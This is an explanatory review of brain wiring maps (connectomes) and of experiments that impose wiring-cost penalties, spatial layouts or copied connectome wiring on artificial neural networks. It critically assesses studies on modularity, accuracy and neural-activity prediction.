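Two neurons can form a synapse only where they touch. Salova and Kovács therefore built a second network for each animal, the contactome, which links every pair of neurons that come within about 40 to 46 nanometres of each other. By their counts, 5.5% of pairs touch in the fly, 6.4% in the mouse and 1.7% in the human fragment. Synapses join one in four touching pairs in the fly, one in 12 in the mouse and one in 27 in the human fragment.

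Once two neurons touch, the chance of a synapse hardly depends on how far apart their centres are. The distance rule therefore seems to come from the shapes of neurons, whose branches seldom reach far. Wiring cost could still be the underlying cause, since it may keep the branches short.

To see which facts about a network matter most, Salova and Kovács generated random networks that matched the real one in some respects and were otherwise as random as possible. No single fact was enough in the mouse:

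- Keeping each neuron's number of partners put connected neurons 2.6 times too far apart on average.
- Keeping the effect of distance produced hubs with only about a tenth as many partners as the largest real one.
- Allowing connections only between touching neurons got the distances nearly right (12% too long), but still made the largest hubs too small and produced too few triangles.

Combining facts worked much better. One model kept each neuron's number of partners and the total length of wire in the network. Where connections are rare, the chance that neurons i and j connect in this model is about

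p ≈ aᵢ · aⱼ · e^(−d/d₀)

where aᵢ and aⱼ are larger for neurons with more partners. Nobody put the exponential into the model. It appears because the most random way to spend a fixed budget of wire is to make each extra micrometre reduce the odds by the same proportion. If the budget applied to squared length instead, the chance would fall as e^(−(d/d₀)²), which is much steeper at long distances. Salova and Kovács take the match with real networks as a sign that plain length is a sensible measure of wiring cost. The contactome weakens that inference a little, because it reproduces the same decline without any budget.

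The gain from each fact can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Salova and Kovács report how probable the real network is under each model, and these probabilities can be converted into the number of bits needed to list the real connections once the model is known.

| Facts supplied to the model | Fly, bits per connection | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
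| Number of connections only | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Each neuron's number of partners | 6.9 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Effect of distance | 6.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Number of partners and total wire length | 5.5 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Which neurons touch | 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Which neurons touch, and number of partners | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

The last two rows look best, but they require the contactome, the list of which neurons touch. In the mouse, that list would take about seven times as many bits as the list of connections itself. The model with a wire budget needs only the neurons' positions, one number per neuron, and one number for the whole network, and it removes about 40% of the mouse's 9.0 bits.

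The remaining 5.4 bits are a lot of uncertainty. Given one connected and one unconnected pair of mouse neurons, the wire-budget model ranks the connected pair higher 96% of the time. But unconnected pairs outnumber connected ones by about 190 to 1, so false alarms are common. Only about a quarter of the pairs the model picks out are connected, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs, compared with about 1 in 190 for random guessing.

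Some of what these models miss may be neuron type, which none of them include. Activity matters too. Bae and colleagues report that mouse neurons with similar responses to visual images are more likely to connect, and that this holds across cortical layers and visual areas. An anatomical map from one moment can't show whether similar responses lead neurons to connect or result from the connection.

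The mouse results also have a sampling problem. The analysis included only uncut neurons, about a tenth of those in the fragment, and neurons with short branches are the most likely to fit inside. The data date from September 2022, when the tracing had more errors. People had corrected 78 neurons with long axons by then, and none of them lay wholly inside the fragment.

### Predicting connections from the shape of the brain

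Francis Normand and colleagues at Monash University model the brain's wiring from its overall shape and ignore single neurons. Xinhua's *Brain shape found to guide neural wiring* (2026) describes the main idea of their study, which appeared in *Cell* in June 2026. A drum's shape determines the patterns in which it can vibrate. The model similarly treats the cortex as a continuous sheet whose shape determines which waves of activity it supports. Connections are more likely between places that support the same resonant patterns, and the model favours broad, low-frequency patterns because they use less energy.

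The model predicted which places connect and where the connections run, in species from mice to humans. The team concludes that brain shape has guided wiring for at least 90 million years of mammalian evolution.

Part of this success should come from distance alone. Neighbouring places rise and fall together in any broad wave, so the model will tend to connect them, as a simple distance rule would. Its more interesting predictions concern places that are far apart but share the same waves. The claim that a brain's shape determines its wiring is harder to establish than the correlation between them. Raj and Chen argued the reverse, that a brain's connections determine its anatomy, and a close match between shape and wiring fits either view. To test which is right, researchers would have to alter the shape of a developing brain and see whether the wiring changes too.

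### A genome is too small to list the connections

The rules of wiring have to be short enough to fit in the genome an animal inherits. DNA has four letters, so each letter can store at most two bits. The simplest way to specify a network is to name the target of every connection, which takes log₂ N bits per connection when there are N neurons to choose from.

| | Worm | Male fly | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
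| Neurons | 302 | 166,391 | about 100 billion |
| Entries in the list | 3,242 | 25.6 million | about 100 trillion |
| Bits per entry | 8.2 | 17.3 | 37 |
| Size of the list | 3 kilobytes | 55 megabytes | 460 terabytes |
| Size of the genome | 25 megabytes | about 45 megabytes | 0.8 gigabytes |

(The human column counts synapses; the other two count connections.)

The worm's genome could hold its wiring list thousands of times over. The fly's list is already slightly larger than its genome. The human list is about 600,000 times too large for the human genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Posfai puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more in *An Exploration of Feasibility of Computing the Connectome Reveals Fundamental Features*. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar calculation in 2019 and called the mismatch a "genomic bottleneck".

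Even if a more efficient code needed only 5.4 bits for each human synapse, as it does for a connection in the mouse fragment once distance and numbers of partners are known, the list would take up nearly 70 terabytes, more than 80,000 times the size of the genome. Animals with larger brains don't have many more genes. Kyllmann and Keesey note that flies, mice and humans all have between about 13,000 and 20,000 protein-coding genes, although a mouse brain has roughly 700 times as many neurons as a fly's and a human brain has hundreds of thousands of times as many.

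The genome must therefore encode a procedure for growing a brain and leave most individual connections unspecified. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, the neurobiologist explains that instructions for growth can be very short even if a description of the result would be long. But nobody can work out the result from the instructions without letting the brain grow.

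One way to keep the instructions short is to write them for types of neuron. In a 2025 preprint, Berg and colleagues sort the male fly's neurons into 11,691 types, an average of 14 neurons each, and 97.5% of the neurons belong to a type that also appears in earlier maps of other flies. Individual connections recur less reliably than types. Salova and Kovács cite earlier work on flies in which connections with many synapses were much more likely to recur in the other hemisphere, or in another fly, than connections with few.

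The genome is too small to hold a full list of connections, but the rules it encodes could be anything from random wiring to a precise plan for each cell type. A brain could start with a very short rule like "connect at random to neurons nearby" and rely on learning for the rest.

The need to save genetic information is a second possible reason for the regularities in the maps. Short local connections save wire, but they are also easy to specify, because a growing axon needs no instructions for finding a neuron next to it. Repeating one small circuit many times saves genetic information even if it saves no wire. A distance rule is therefore weaker evidence for wiring economy than it would be if wire were the only scarce resource.

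### What the maps leave out

Even a complete map contains only some of the synapses. Software detected about 312 million places in the male fly where a neuron receives a signal, but only 40% of them link two neurons whose tracing people had corrected. The rest mostly end on small fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. The software also missed about 19% of the true synaptic sites, and about 18% of those it reported were false. In Scheffer and colleagues' partial fly map, the share of synapses with both ends traced ranged from 85% in one region to 16% in another, so differences in density between regions may partly reflect tracing quality.

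The number of synapses is also only a rough guide to how strongly one neuron affects another. Scheffer and colleagues use it to measure strength but acknowledge that they do not know how active or strong each synapse is. Their images do not show whether a fly synapse excites or inhibits. For the female fly, Lin and colleagues used a program that predicts which of six transmitters a synapse releases, but one of these, glutamate, can excite or inhibit.

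Some signals pass between neurons without chemical synapses. Gap junctions, which carry electric current directly between cells, are too small to detect reliably in most of the large datasets. Neuromodulators, chemicals that can change how whole circuits behave, may act on neurons that receive no synapse from the cell that released them. Anyone who simulates a fly's brain from its wiring must guess these missing quantities or fit them to other data.

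Each map also records one animal at one moment, so it does not show which synapses were growing, shrinking or about to disappear when the animal died. Comparing many individuals would show how much wiring varies with age, experience and genes, but Kyllmann and Keesey count only a handful of published connectomes even for the worm.

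## What happens when artificial networks are charged for wire length?

A map of a finished brain cannot show why its connections are short, so researchers have trained artificial networks with and without a penalty on wire length. In networks of 50 to 400 units, the penalty shortens connections, usually makes the network more modular, and often reduces accuracy only slightly. It is less clear how much these effects depend on penalizing length, because an equal penalty on every connection, regardless of length, produces some of them too.

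### How the charge works

An artificial network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, to reduce a score called the loss. The loss is high when the network makes many errors. To charge for wire, researchers give each unit a position in an imaginary space and add a wiring penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ·Σ|w|·d

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is the distance between its two units, and λ sets how strongly wire is penalised. If |w| represents the cross-sectional area of an axon, |w|·d is the axon's volume. If d is 1 for every connection, the formula becomes L1 regularisation, a standard method that pushes all weights towards zero regardless of the units' positions.

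Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose two connections both have a weight of 0.5, but one spans a distance of 1 and the other 5. Let λ be 0.01 and the learning rate, which sets the step size, be 0.1. The penalty alone lowers each weight by 0.1 × 0.01 × d per step, so after one step the short connection has a weight of 0.499 and the long one 0.495. If neither helped with the task, the long connection would reach a weight of zero after 100 steps and the short one after 500.

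A useful connection settles at the weight where a slight increase would reduce the task loss by as much as it adds to the penalty. At that point, a small increase in the long connection's weight has to reduce the task loss five times as much as the same increase in the short one's. (Most of the studies below used Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each step, which would change how fast the weights shrink but not where they balance.) A network can still keep long connections with little penalty by making them weak, since a weight of 0.1 over a distance of 5 adds the same penalty as a weight of 0.5 over a distance of 1.

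Some researchers also multiply each term by the communicability of the two units, which measures how easily signals can pass between them by any route. It is an entry in the matrix

C = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

where A is the matrix of weights, each divided by the square root of the product of its two units' total weights. The successive terms count routes of one step, two steps, three steps and so on, with less and less importance.

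In the six-node network of two triangles joined by an edge, with equal weights, the communicability is 0.64 between A and B and 0.38 between C and D. A and B can also reach each other through C, whereas the edge from C to D is the only link between the triangles, and C and D each divide their traffic among more connections. For the same length and weight, the penalty is therefore 40% lower for the edge between C and D than for the one between A and B. The weighted penalty is largest for long connections that duplicate other routes.

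### Modules and mixed coding in 100 units

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, applied the combined penalty to recurrent networks. The units of a recurrent network send signals back to one another, so the network can hold information over time. The team reports that three features of primate cortex emerged together:

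- The networks became modular and small-world.
- Units with similar functions ended up near one another.
- Single units responded to mixtures of task features, such as the goal and the available choices, a pattern called mixed selectivity.

The networks also developed hubs, according to Gates Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023). Achterberg and colleagues conclude that features neuroscientists usually study separately may share an origin in the need to solve problems with limited resources. The experiment shows that a task and a wiring penalty are enough to produce these features in a small network, but it does not show that brains acquired them for the same reason. Mixed selectivity is the least distinctive of the three, because a unit that just sums random inputs also responds to mixtures.

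*Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, separates the parts of the penalty by comparing four versions: plain L1, distance, communicability, and distance with communicability. The group trained 1,000 networks with each, gradually raising λ, and analysed those that scored above 90%. Each network had 100 units on a 5 × 5 × 4 grid. It received a goal location in one corner of a small map for 20 time steps, had to retain it for 10 more, and then had to select whichever of two options was closer to it. For each penalty, the group also trained 100 networks whose units fire in spikes, like neurons, on the harder task of recognising spoken digits.

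In both tasks, modularity rose during training even in the L1 networks, but it rose further with the combined penalty. The larger difference was in how the networks distributed their weight. Sheeran and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is high when weight is spread evenly over many connections and low when a few connections hold most of it. Modular L1 networks had high entropy. With the combined penalty, the more modular a network was, the lower its entropy. Networks with the distance penalty alone had the lowest entropy, so communicability isn't needed for this effect.

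The length of a connection explained only a small part of the variation in weights. In the spatial networks the team plotted, the correlation between a connection's length and its share of the weight was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, so length accounted for about 18% of the variation at the halfway point and 8% at the end.

The penalty also changed the networks' activity. Because the distance between two units is the same in both directions, the penalty applies equally to both connections between them, and their weights became more similar. In a simple linear network, perfectly matched weights rule out oscillations, leaving patterns of activity that each grow or fade at their own rate. Sheeran and colleagues found a wider spread of these rates than in L1 networks. They suggest that limits on wiring may give brains a greater variety of timescales, but they did not test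 this in brains.

### From 50 units to 200

If wire becomes a heavier burden as networks grow, a wiring penalty should affect large networks differently from small ones. Aslan and Nitschke (*Paying the Price for Reach*, 2025) tested the combined penalty on recurrent networks of 50, 100 and 200 units, training 20 networks for each combination of size and λ. The networks had to remember a season through a delay and then decide whether a food of a certain colour was safe to eat.

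As the wiring penalty λ rose from 0.01 to 0.25, the median connection became shorter at every network size, though a few long connections usually remained. Modularity (Q) rose to about 0.15–0.18 in the two larger sizes. In the 50-unit networks, Q was about 0.26 at low penalties, then fell and rose again. Networks of all three sizes were small-world throughout.

Aslan and Nitschke recommend a λ between 0.05 and 0.10 and conclude that the best value falls as networks grow. Their accuracy results do not support that conclusion. The λ with the highest accuracy rose from 0.03 for 50 units to 0.05 for 100, then fell to 0.01 for 200, and accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between sizes at any λ.

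The same λ also initially penalizes a connection of a given weight less in a larger network. In a dense, evenly connected network of N units, the communicability of any two units is about 1.7/N, so it is a quarter as large with 200 units as with 50. If the grid spacing stays the same, the average distance between units is about 60% longer. A connection in the largest network is therefore initially penalized about 40% as much as one of the same weight in the smallest. This may partly explain why the smallest networks were the most modular at low penalties.

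A network can score well on this task without remembering the season. Yellow food is always safe, black food never is, and each of the other four colours is safe in only one season. A network that ate only yellow food would be right 83% of the time if all combinations of colour and season were equally common. The lowest average accuracy, 88.3% for networks of 200 units at a λ of 0.16, is less than a third of the way from 83% to a perfect score, so a strong penalty may have substantially impaired memory.

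A fourfold range of sizes is far too narrow to establish a scaling law, because exponents of 1.2 and 1.3 would give predictions only 15% apart over that range. The largest of these networks has 40,000 recurrent weights, which is tiny compared with current AI models.

### Holding the number of connections fixed

A wiring penalty that drives weights to zero leaves a sparser network, and sparse networks tend to have high modularity (Q). *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (Zhang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by fixing the number of connections. Its main networks had 131 recurrent units at random points on a circle, with fewer than 10% of the possible connections. During training, the program regularly removed some connections and added the same number elsewhere. In the wiring-cost version, it also penalized weight times distance and was more likely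 to add short connections than long ones.

The team tested four kinds of recurrent network and three rewiring methods on hand gestures, handwritten digits and human activities. Networks with a wiring penalty were generally more accurate than those without one. In one series of tests on human activities, accuracy rose slightly or stayed level as the penalty increased, then fell as it increased further. Modularity and clustering peaked near the range where accuracy was highest.

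Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from ordinary regularisation, which stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the wiring cost could also do better than L1 and L2, the latter of which penalises squared weights. They suggest that distance narrows the search for good solutions. It also removes a redundancy, since in a network without positions, swapping any two inner units changes neither what the network computes nor its cost.

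To find out whether the modules had separate functions, Zhang and colleagues disabled one module at a time and measured accuracy on seven categories of activity. The damage varied more between categories and between modules in networks with the wiring cost, a statistically significant difference for all three rewiring methods. But networks without the cost had more modules, so each module was smaller on average. Disabling fewer units would do less damage, which could produce smaller differences even if the modules were equally specialised. A fairer test would compare disabling each module with disabling the same number of random units.

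The team then placed units at the positions of real neurons, using 279 neurons from *C. elegans* and 177 from the larva of a sea squirt, *Ciona intestinalis*. Each network had as many connections as the animal, but training determined where they went. At an intermediate penalty, the distribution of connection lengths came close to the animal's. Some penalty was likely to give a fairly close match, because raising it moves the networks from connections that are too long towards ones that are too short. The more interesting result is that accuracy was still high at that intermediate penalty. The match is only in lengths, however, and a network can have the right lengths while connecting the wrong neurons.

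### Units at the positions of human brain regions

Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, gave 100 units the positions of 100 regions in the left half of the human cortex. The networks had to remember a stimulus and respond only when the same stimulus appeared again. The team trained three kinds of network, 100 of each. The first had no spatial limits. The second received input only through 14 visual regions and gave its answer only through 27 regions of a brain network associated with higher thought. The third had the same restrictions, plus a penalty based on the distances between regions.

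| Network | Final accuracy | Training rounds until performance levelled off | Match with human brain activity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial limits | 92.0% | 4,019 | about 0 |
| Restricted input and output | 74.3% | 21,150 | about 0 |
| The same, with brain distances | 75.9% | 11,729 | 5.5 |
| The same, with shuffled brain distances | – | – | 3.4 |

*Standard deviations above a random pattern of the same complexity.

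The brain distances hardly changed accuracy compared with the variation of 6 to 10 percentage points between individual networks, but they nearly halved the training time compared with the second group. Restricting the input and output lowered accuracy and lengthened training by far more than the distances made up for.

For the last column, Beyh and colleagues compared the main patterns of activity in each network with brain scans of 100 adults doing a different memory task. Only the networks with a distance penalty matched the scans better than chance. To test whether the brain's real layout mattered, the team rotated the regions to new positions 200 times, keeping neighbours roughly together, and trained five new networks for each rotation. These networks reached about 60% of the original match, so any smooth layout produces most of the effect. But none of the 200 layouts did as well as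 the real one, which is good evidence that the positions of particular regions matter too. The learning-speed result has no comparable control.

The penalty equals λ(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the weights and the closeness of the units. Unlike a usual wiring cost, it doesn't change when every weight is doubled, although a separate L2 penalty discourages large weights. A strong inhibitory connection between distant regions can even reduce the correlation penalty, because its weight is negative. The experiment therefore shows the effect of making a network resemble a spatial map, which is related to but different from making it save wire.

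The weights matched the map most closely early in training, when accuracy was still zero. As the networks learned the task, the match weakened and longer connections, hubs and greater clustering appeared. The correlation between weight and length that Sheeran and colleagues found also weakened late in training. A simple spatial layout may be easy to learn first, and the task may then determine which departures from it are worth the extra wire length.

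### Moving the units as well as the weights

The penalties so far leave units in place, so training can only rewire the network. If units can also move, the problem includes component placement. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, combined rewiring and placement in a method called brain-inspired modular training. It penalizes each connection by its weight times its length and, every 200 training steps, looks for pairs of units in the same layer that would need less wire if swapped. Each unit keeps its connections when it moves, so a swap changes the length of the wires but not what the network computes. The method tries swaps only for the most strongly connected units, because testing every arrangement would take too long.

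Swaps help because gradient descent can get stuck. If an important unit sits far from its partners, weakening its connections would harm performance, so training keeps them despite the wire-length penalty. A swap can shorten them without harming performance.

Gradient descent could also move units to better positions. The wiring penalty would then pull each unit towards its partners, with a force proportional to the weight of each connection, like the strings in the Steiner problem. Unless something kept them apart, all the units would collapse to a single point, where the total wire length is zero. Swapping avoids this because units only trade places among fixed positions.

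Brain-inspired modular training is meant to make networks easier to interpret. One network was trained to calculate two formulas, each using a different pair of its four inputs. It split into two visibly separate parts, one for each formula. Another network learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three parallel modules, and disabling any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

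The sharp drop in performance when one module is removed suggests that each of the three supplies part of the evidence and the network adds the parts together. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but if each could find the answer alone, the remaining two should have been enough. The modules were easy to see here, but working out what they did took further experiments.

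The wire-length penalty left the addition network and two others at 100% accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5% to 98.0%, which is a third more mistakes. For two of three sets of formulas, the error rose about 8-fold and 11-fold, though it started very small. Changing the random initial weights by about a millionth produced a noticeably different network, so the modules are one of many possible solutions to the task.

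*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a recurrent network with 400 units on a square grid, which learned 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. The trained network relied mainly on about 100 units, and those that took part in similar tasks lay close together. The team shuffled these units' positions 10,000 times and found that the real arrangement was far more clustered than the shuffled ones. Networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty were no more clustered than chance.

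Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the method helps software find a circuit, the small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The software gives a digit-reading network an 8 and then a 3, and copies one unit's activity from the first run into the second. If the output moves towards the output for an 8, the unit probably helps detect closed loops, which a 3 lacks. Nainani compared five training methods and reports that brain-inspired modular training made circuits better, sparser and quicker to find.

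This is encouraging, but the comparison used one trained network per method. Nainani repeated the measurements on 50 samples of images, which shows how much the results vary between images but not between training runs. Variation between runs matters because a tiny change in the initial weights can change the method's outcome. The networks were also small and trained to recognize digits, whereas the purpose of automating the search is to study large language models, which are too big to examine by hand.

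### Language models with a spatial layout

Two projects have given language models a spatial layout, but neither charges for wire length directly. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2025) arranged the units of each layer on a two-dimensional grid and trained the model to predict the next word while also rewarding nearby units for responding alike. The added term is

½ · (1 − r)

where r is the correlation, across pairs of units, between the similarity of their responses and the inverse of their distance. The idea is that units with similar responses often need to exchange signals or receive the same ones, so keeping them together would save wire in a brain. In the model itself, the connections between layers stay as dense as before.

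TopoLM's units formed clusters that responded to particular kinds of words, similar to clusters in the language areas of the human brain, but the model predicted text slightly less well. Its validation loss, measured on text not used in training, was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the same model without the spatial term. A loss of 3.075 is equivalent to the average uncertainty of choosing among 21.7 equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words), 12% more than the 19.4 for the model without the spatial term.

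Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2024) came closer to saving wire in *Topoformer*. They changed attention, the mechanism a language model uses to combine information from different words. One change pools signals from neighbouring units before comparing words, and another replaces a fully connected layer with one that connects each unit only to nearby units. Units with similar responses then cluster without an extra term in the loss. The team reports that its larger model performed about as well on language benchmarks as a version without the layout.

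The two models differ in design and training, and the teams measured performance differently, so the results do not show that local connections produce clusters with less loss of performance than a similarity term does. Both models are also far smaller than current language models, so it is unknown how much a spatial layout would reduce performance at that scale.

### Does distance matter, or only sparsity?

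The spatial clustering of similar units must come from distance or something that depends on it. Under L1 regularization, moving every unit to a random position changes neither the loss nor the penalty, so training does not favor one layout over another.

It is harder to tell whether penalizing length in particular matters for modularity, because L1 networks became modular too, and Clune and colleagues had found that penalizing the number of connections in evolved networks worked about as well as penalizing their length. The two penalties also differ in size at the same λ. The average distance on Sheeran and colleagues' grid is about 3, so the distance penalty on a typical connection is roughly three times the L1 penalty. Sheeran and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing networks across a range of λ.

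Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that wire length itself affects modularity, since their networks kept the same number of connections. But some of the effect is simple geometry, because short connections alone can produce high clustering and a high Q, even in an untrained network.

The evidence that penalising distance improves performance is mixed. Liu, Gan and Tegmark removed the smallest weights from networks trained on a simple problem. With the same number of weights left, networks trained with a distance penalty had lower error than those trained with L1. Swapping made little further difference. Liu, Khona and colleagues found that the distance penalty also gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than L1 in the 400-unit network. But this advantage disappeared when they arranged the units in a line, and was also absent when they used a line of units for a harder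 set of 84 tasks. In those cases, the penalty organised the network in space without making it more accurate or sparser.

Researchers could test the role of distance more directly by giving each connection a random penalty, drawn from the same range as the real distances. Random penalties would also favour some connections over others and remove the redundancy that Zhang and colleagues describe. But they would not depend on the units' positions, so two units with low-penalty connections to a third would not usually have a low-penalty connection to each other. If accuracy improved just as much with random penalties, the benefit would come from penalising connections unequally and not from space. If modularity fell to the level of L1 networks, this would confirm that geometry produces the extra modules.

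## Does copying a brain's wiring diagram improve an artificial network?

With a wiring penalty, training determines which connections remain. Researchers can instead copy the connections from a connectome and train only their strengths or only the network's output. Some do this to predict how the brain's neurons behave, and others to build a network that performs better than one with ordinary wiring.

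Networks that copy a brain's wiring diagram have predicted neural activity well, at least in the fly's visual system. The evidence that copying improves performance is mixed and depends heavily on which networks the copy is compared with. Accurate prediction doesn't show better performance, because a model could reproduce the activity of every neuron in a circuit and still detect motion no better than a network with random connections.

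### Predicting what neurons do

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how quickly each neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model of a circuit on the task the circuit performs could supply these missing values. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types from the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 1.5 million connections. All neurons of one type shared the same properties, and all connections from one type to another had the same strength per synapse, so training had to find only 734 parameters. The team trained 50 versions of the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using recordings of neural activity, and compared the results with 26 experimental studies.

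Many fly neurons respond mainly when light gets brighter or mainly when it gets darker. Taken together, the models correctly predicted the preference of all 32 cell types whose preference is known from experiments. They also identified the T4 and T5 cells, which are known to respond to motion in particular directions.

The models did not need training to predict the brightness preferences. Models with the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers also predicted them accurately, as long as they included which connections excite and which inhibit. Predicting preferences for direction of motion was harder and required both the detailed map and training on the task. Models with random values did poorly, and so did trained models that included only which cell types connect, without the connections of individual neurons.

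Even the two together left some ambiguity. The real T4c cell responds to upward motion, but the 50 models fell into three groups, in which it preferred upward motion, downward motion or neither. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. These differ by only about 1%, so task performance barely distinguishes the right mechanism from the wrong ones. A recording from T4c would distinguish them easily. It would also settle the behaviour of two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, which had the correct brightness preferences in the models where T4c preferred upward motion.

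Sparse wiring makes it easier to predict the activity of a network's units from its connections, because fewer connection strengths are unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues showed this with artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections but not their strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. The activity of matching units had a correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When the copy also included rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

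Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many neurons researchers would need to record to remove the ambiguity. They used a simulated "teacher" network to stand in for the brain, and a "student" network that had the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and then checked its predictions for the rest.

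A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance. The minimum depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, not on the size of the network. If the activity of 100,000 neurons is always a mixture of a few patterns, recording a few neurons may be enough to predict much of the activity in the rest. Without the connectome, a student network that matched the recorded neurons could not predict the others. The theory can also be used to choose which neurons to record first. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied it to networks based on two fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks head direction in the adult.

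In these tests, the student differs from the teacher only in values that training can adjust. A model of a real brain also has equations that are wrong to some degree and may leave out signals such as neuromodulators, so it could need more recordings.

### What should the random network keep?

To find out whether a brain's wiring improves performance, researchers train the same network with randomised wiring and compare the two. A naive randomisation keeps the same number of neurons and connections but places the connections at random. In a network the size of Lappalainen and colleagues' model, nearly every neuron would then receive 33 connections, give or take a dozen. The number varies far more widely in real brains, so any difference in performance might come from hubs (neurons with unusually many connections) rather than from which neurons connect to which.

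A degree-preserving random network removes this difference. In this null model, every neuron keeps the same number of incoming connections and the same number of outgoing connections. To build one, a program repeatedly picks two connections, such as A to B and C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A connects to D and C to B.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, made both comparisons using Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model. The task was to identify the direction of a moving edge. The fly's wiring looked much better at first, but both networks had started from values already trained on that wiring, which put the randomly wired network at a disadvantage.

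| Starting values | Random network | Difference in loss* | Difference in activity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fly's wiring | Naive | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| The same untrained values for both | Naive | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| The same untrained values for both | Degree-preserving | 0.000 | −0.011 |

*Each number is the random network's activity minus the fly network's after five training steps. Positive numbers favour the fly network, since lower activity would use less energy in a brain.

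The starting values explain nearly all of the apparent advantage. Switching to a degree-preserving network after that changed little, although it removed the small remaining difference in activity. With five rewired networks and three random starts each, the average loss was 0.516 for the fly network and 0.517 for the rewired networks.

This discredits the original comparison, but it is weak evidence that the fly's wiring has no advantage. The networks trained for only 5 or 10 steps and still had a loss of about 0.5. If the loss averages the error over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual, a network that always output zero would also score 0.5. The networks had probably learned almost nothing, so an advantage from any wiring would have been hard to detect. The "random" network also kept at least two thirds of the fly's own wiring, because Dhiman made only about 0.17 swaps per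 connection.

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) ran a more thorough test and got the opposite result. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, they used the full map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord and trained one number per connection, starting from random values. To make the degree-preserving networks, they made five swaps per connection, which left less than 1% of the original wiring.

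One task was to add two numbers with a sum of at most 100. The network with the fly's wiring solved 92.8% of unseen problems, averaged over four training runs, and the rewired networks solved 67.9%. In the other task, the network received signals through the fly's leg sensors and had to match two events, in either order, with the right descriptions. Chance accuracy was 16.7%. The network with the fly's wiring scored 71.4%, and 20 rewired networks scored between 37.0% and 58.9%. With other input and output neurons, the advantage was smaller but remained.

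The fly's wiring therefore has some useful property beyond the number of connections per neuron, possibly its short loops. About 30% of the fly's connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with 0.5% after rewiring. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained every possible network of three or four neurons on every possible yes-or-no function of its inputs. Networks with loops of two or three neurons could generally compute more of the functions. Cho and colleagues could test this explanation with random networks that keep the number of two-way connections.

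Beating rewired networks is also a much easier test than beating ordinary ones. The only conventional network in the comparison was a fully connected one with about as many weights but only 5,058 units. It scored 8.7% on the description task, below chance, so it had evidently failed to learn with these settings.

### Training only the readout

Training that changes the connection strengths can compensate for poor wiring. Reservoir computing avoids this by keeping the recurrent connections fixed and training only the readout, a weighted sum of the units' activity, as in the reservoirs that Dehghani evolved. Reservoirs usually have random connections, but *Connectome-based reservoir computing with the conn2res toolbox* (Suárez, Mihalik and colleagues, 2024) provides software that replaces them with a connectome.

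Several teams have found that human connectomes make better reservoirs than rewired versions of themselves. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, point out that rewiring changes both which brain regions connect and which connections are strong. To separate the two effects, they kept the real connections and reassigned the strengths by the same rule as in the rewired networks, so any remaining advantage over those networks must come from the wiring.

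They tested the brain maps of 200 adults, each with 83 regions, on predicting a signal that depends on its own recent history. The real networks beat the average rewired network, in which each region kept its number of connections, by 0.98 standard deviations. When they treated connection strengths the same way in the real and rewired networks, the advantage fell to 0.70, so the placement of strong connections accounted for 28% of the original effect. With two other ways of assigning strengths to the rewired networks, that share was 56% and 75%.

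Newborns had a larger wiring advantage, 2.28 standard deviations across 524 babies, but their scans were processed differently from the adults', so the two results can't be compared fairly. Bertamini and colleagues got a more informative result from artificial small-world networks, which were not based on brains. These networks matched the newborn networks in size, number of connections and connection strengths, and did at least as well. When the team redirected enough connections at random to destroy the small-world pattern, the advantage over rewired networks fell from 3.18 standard deviations to 0.08.

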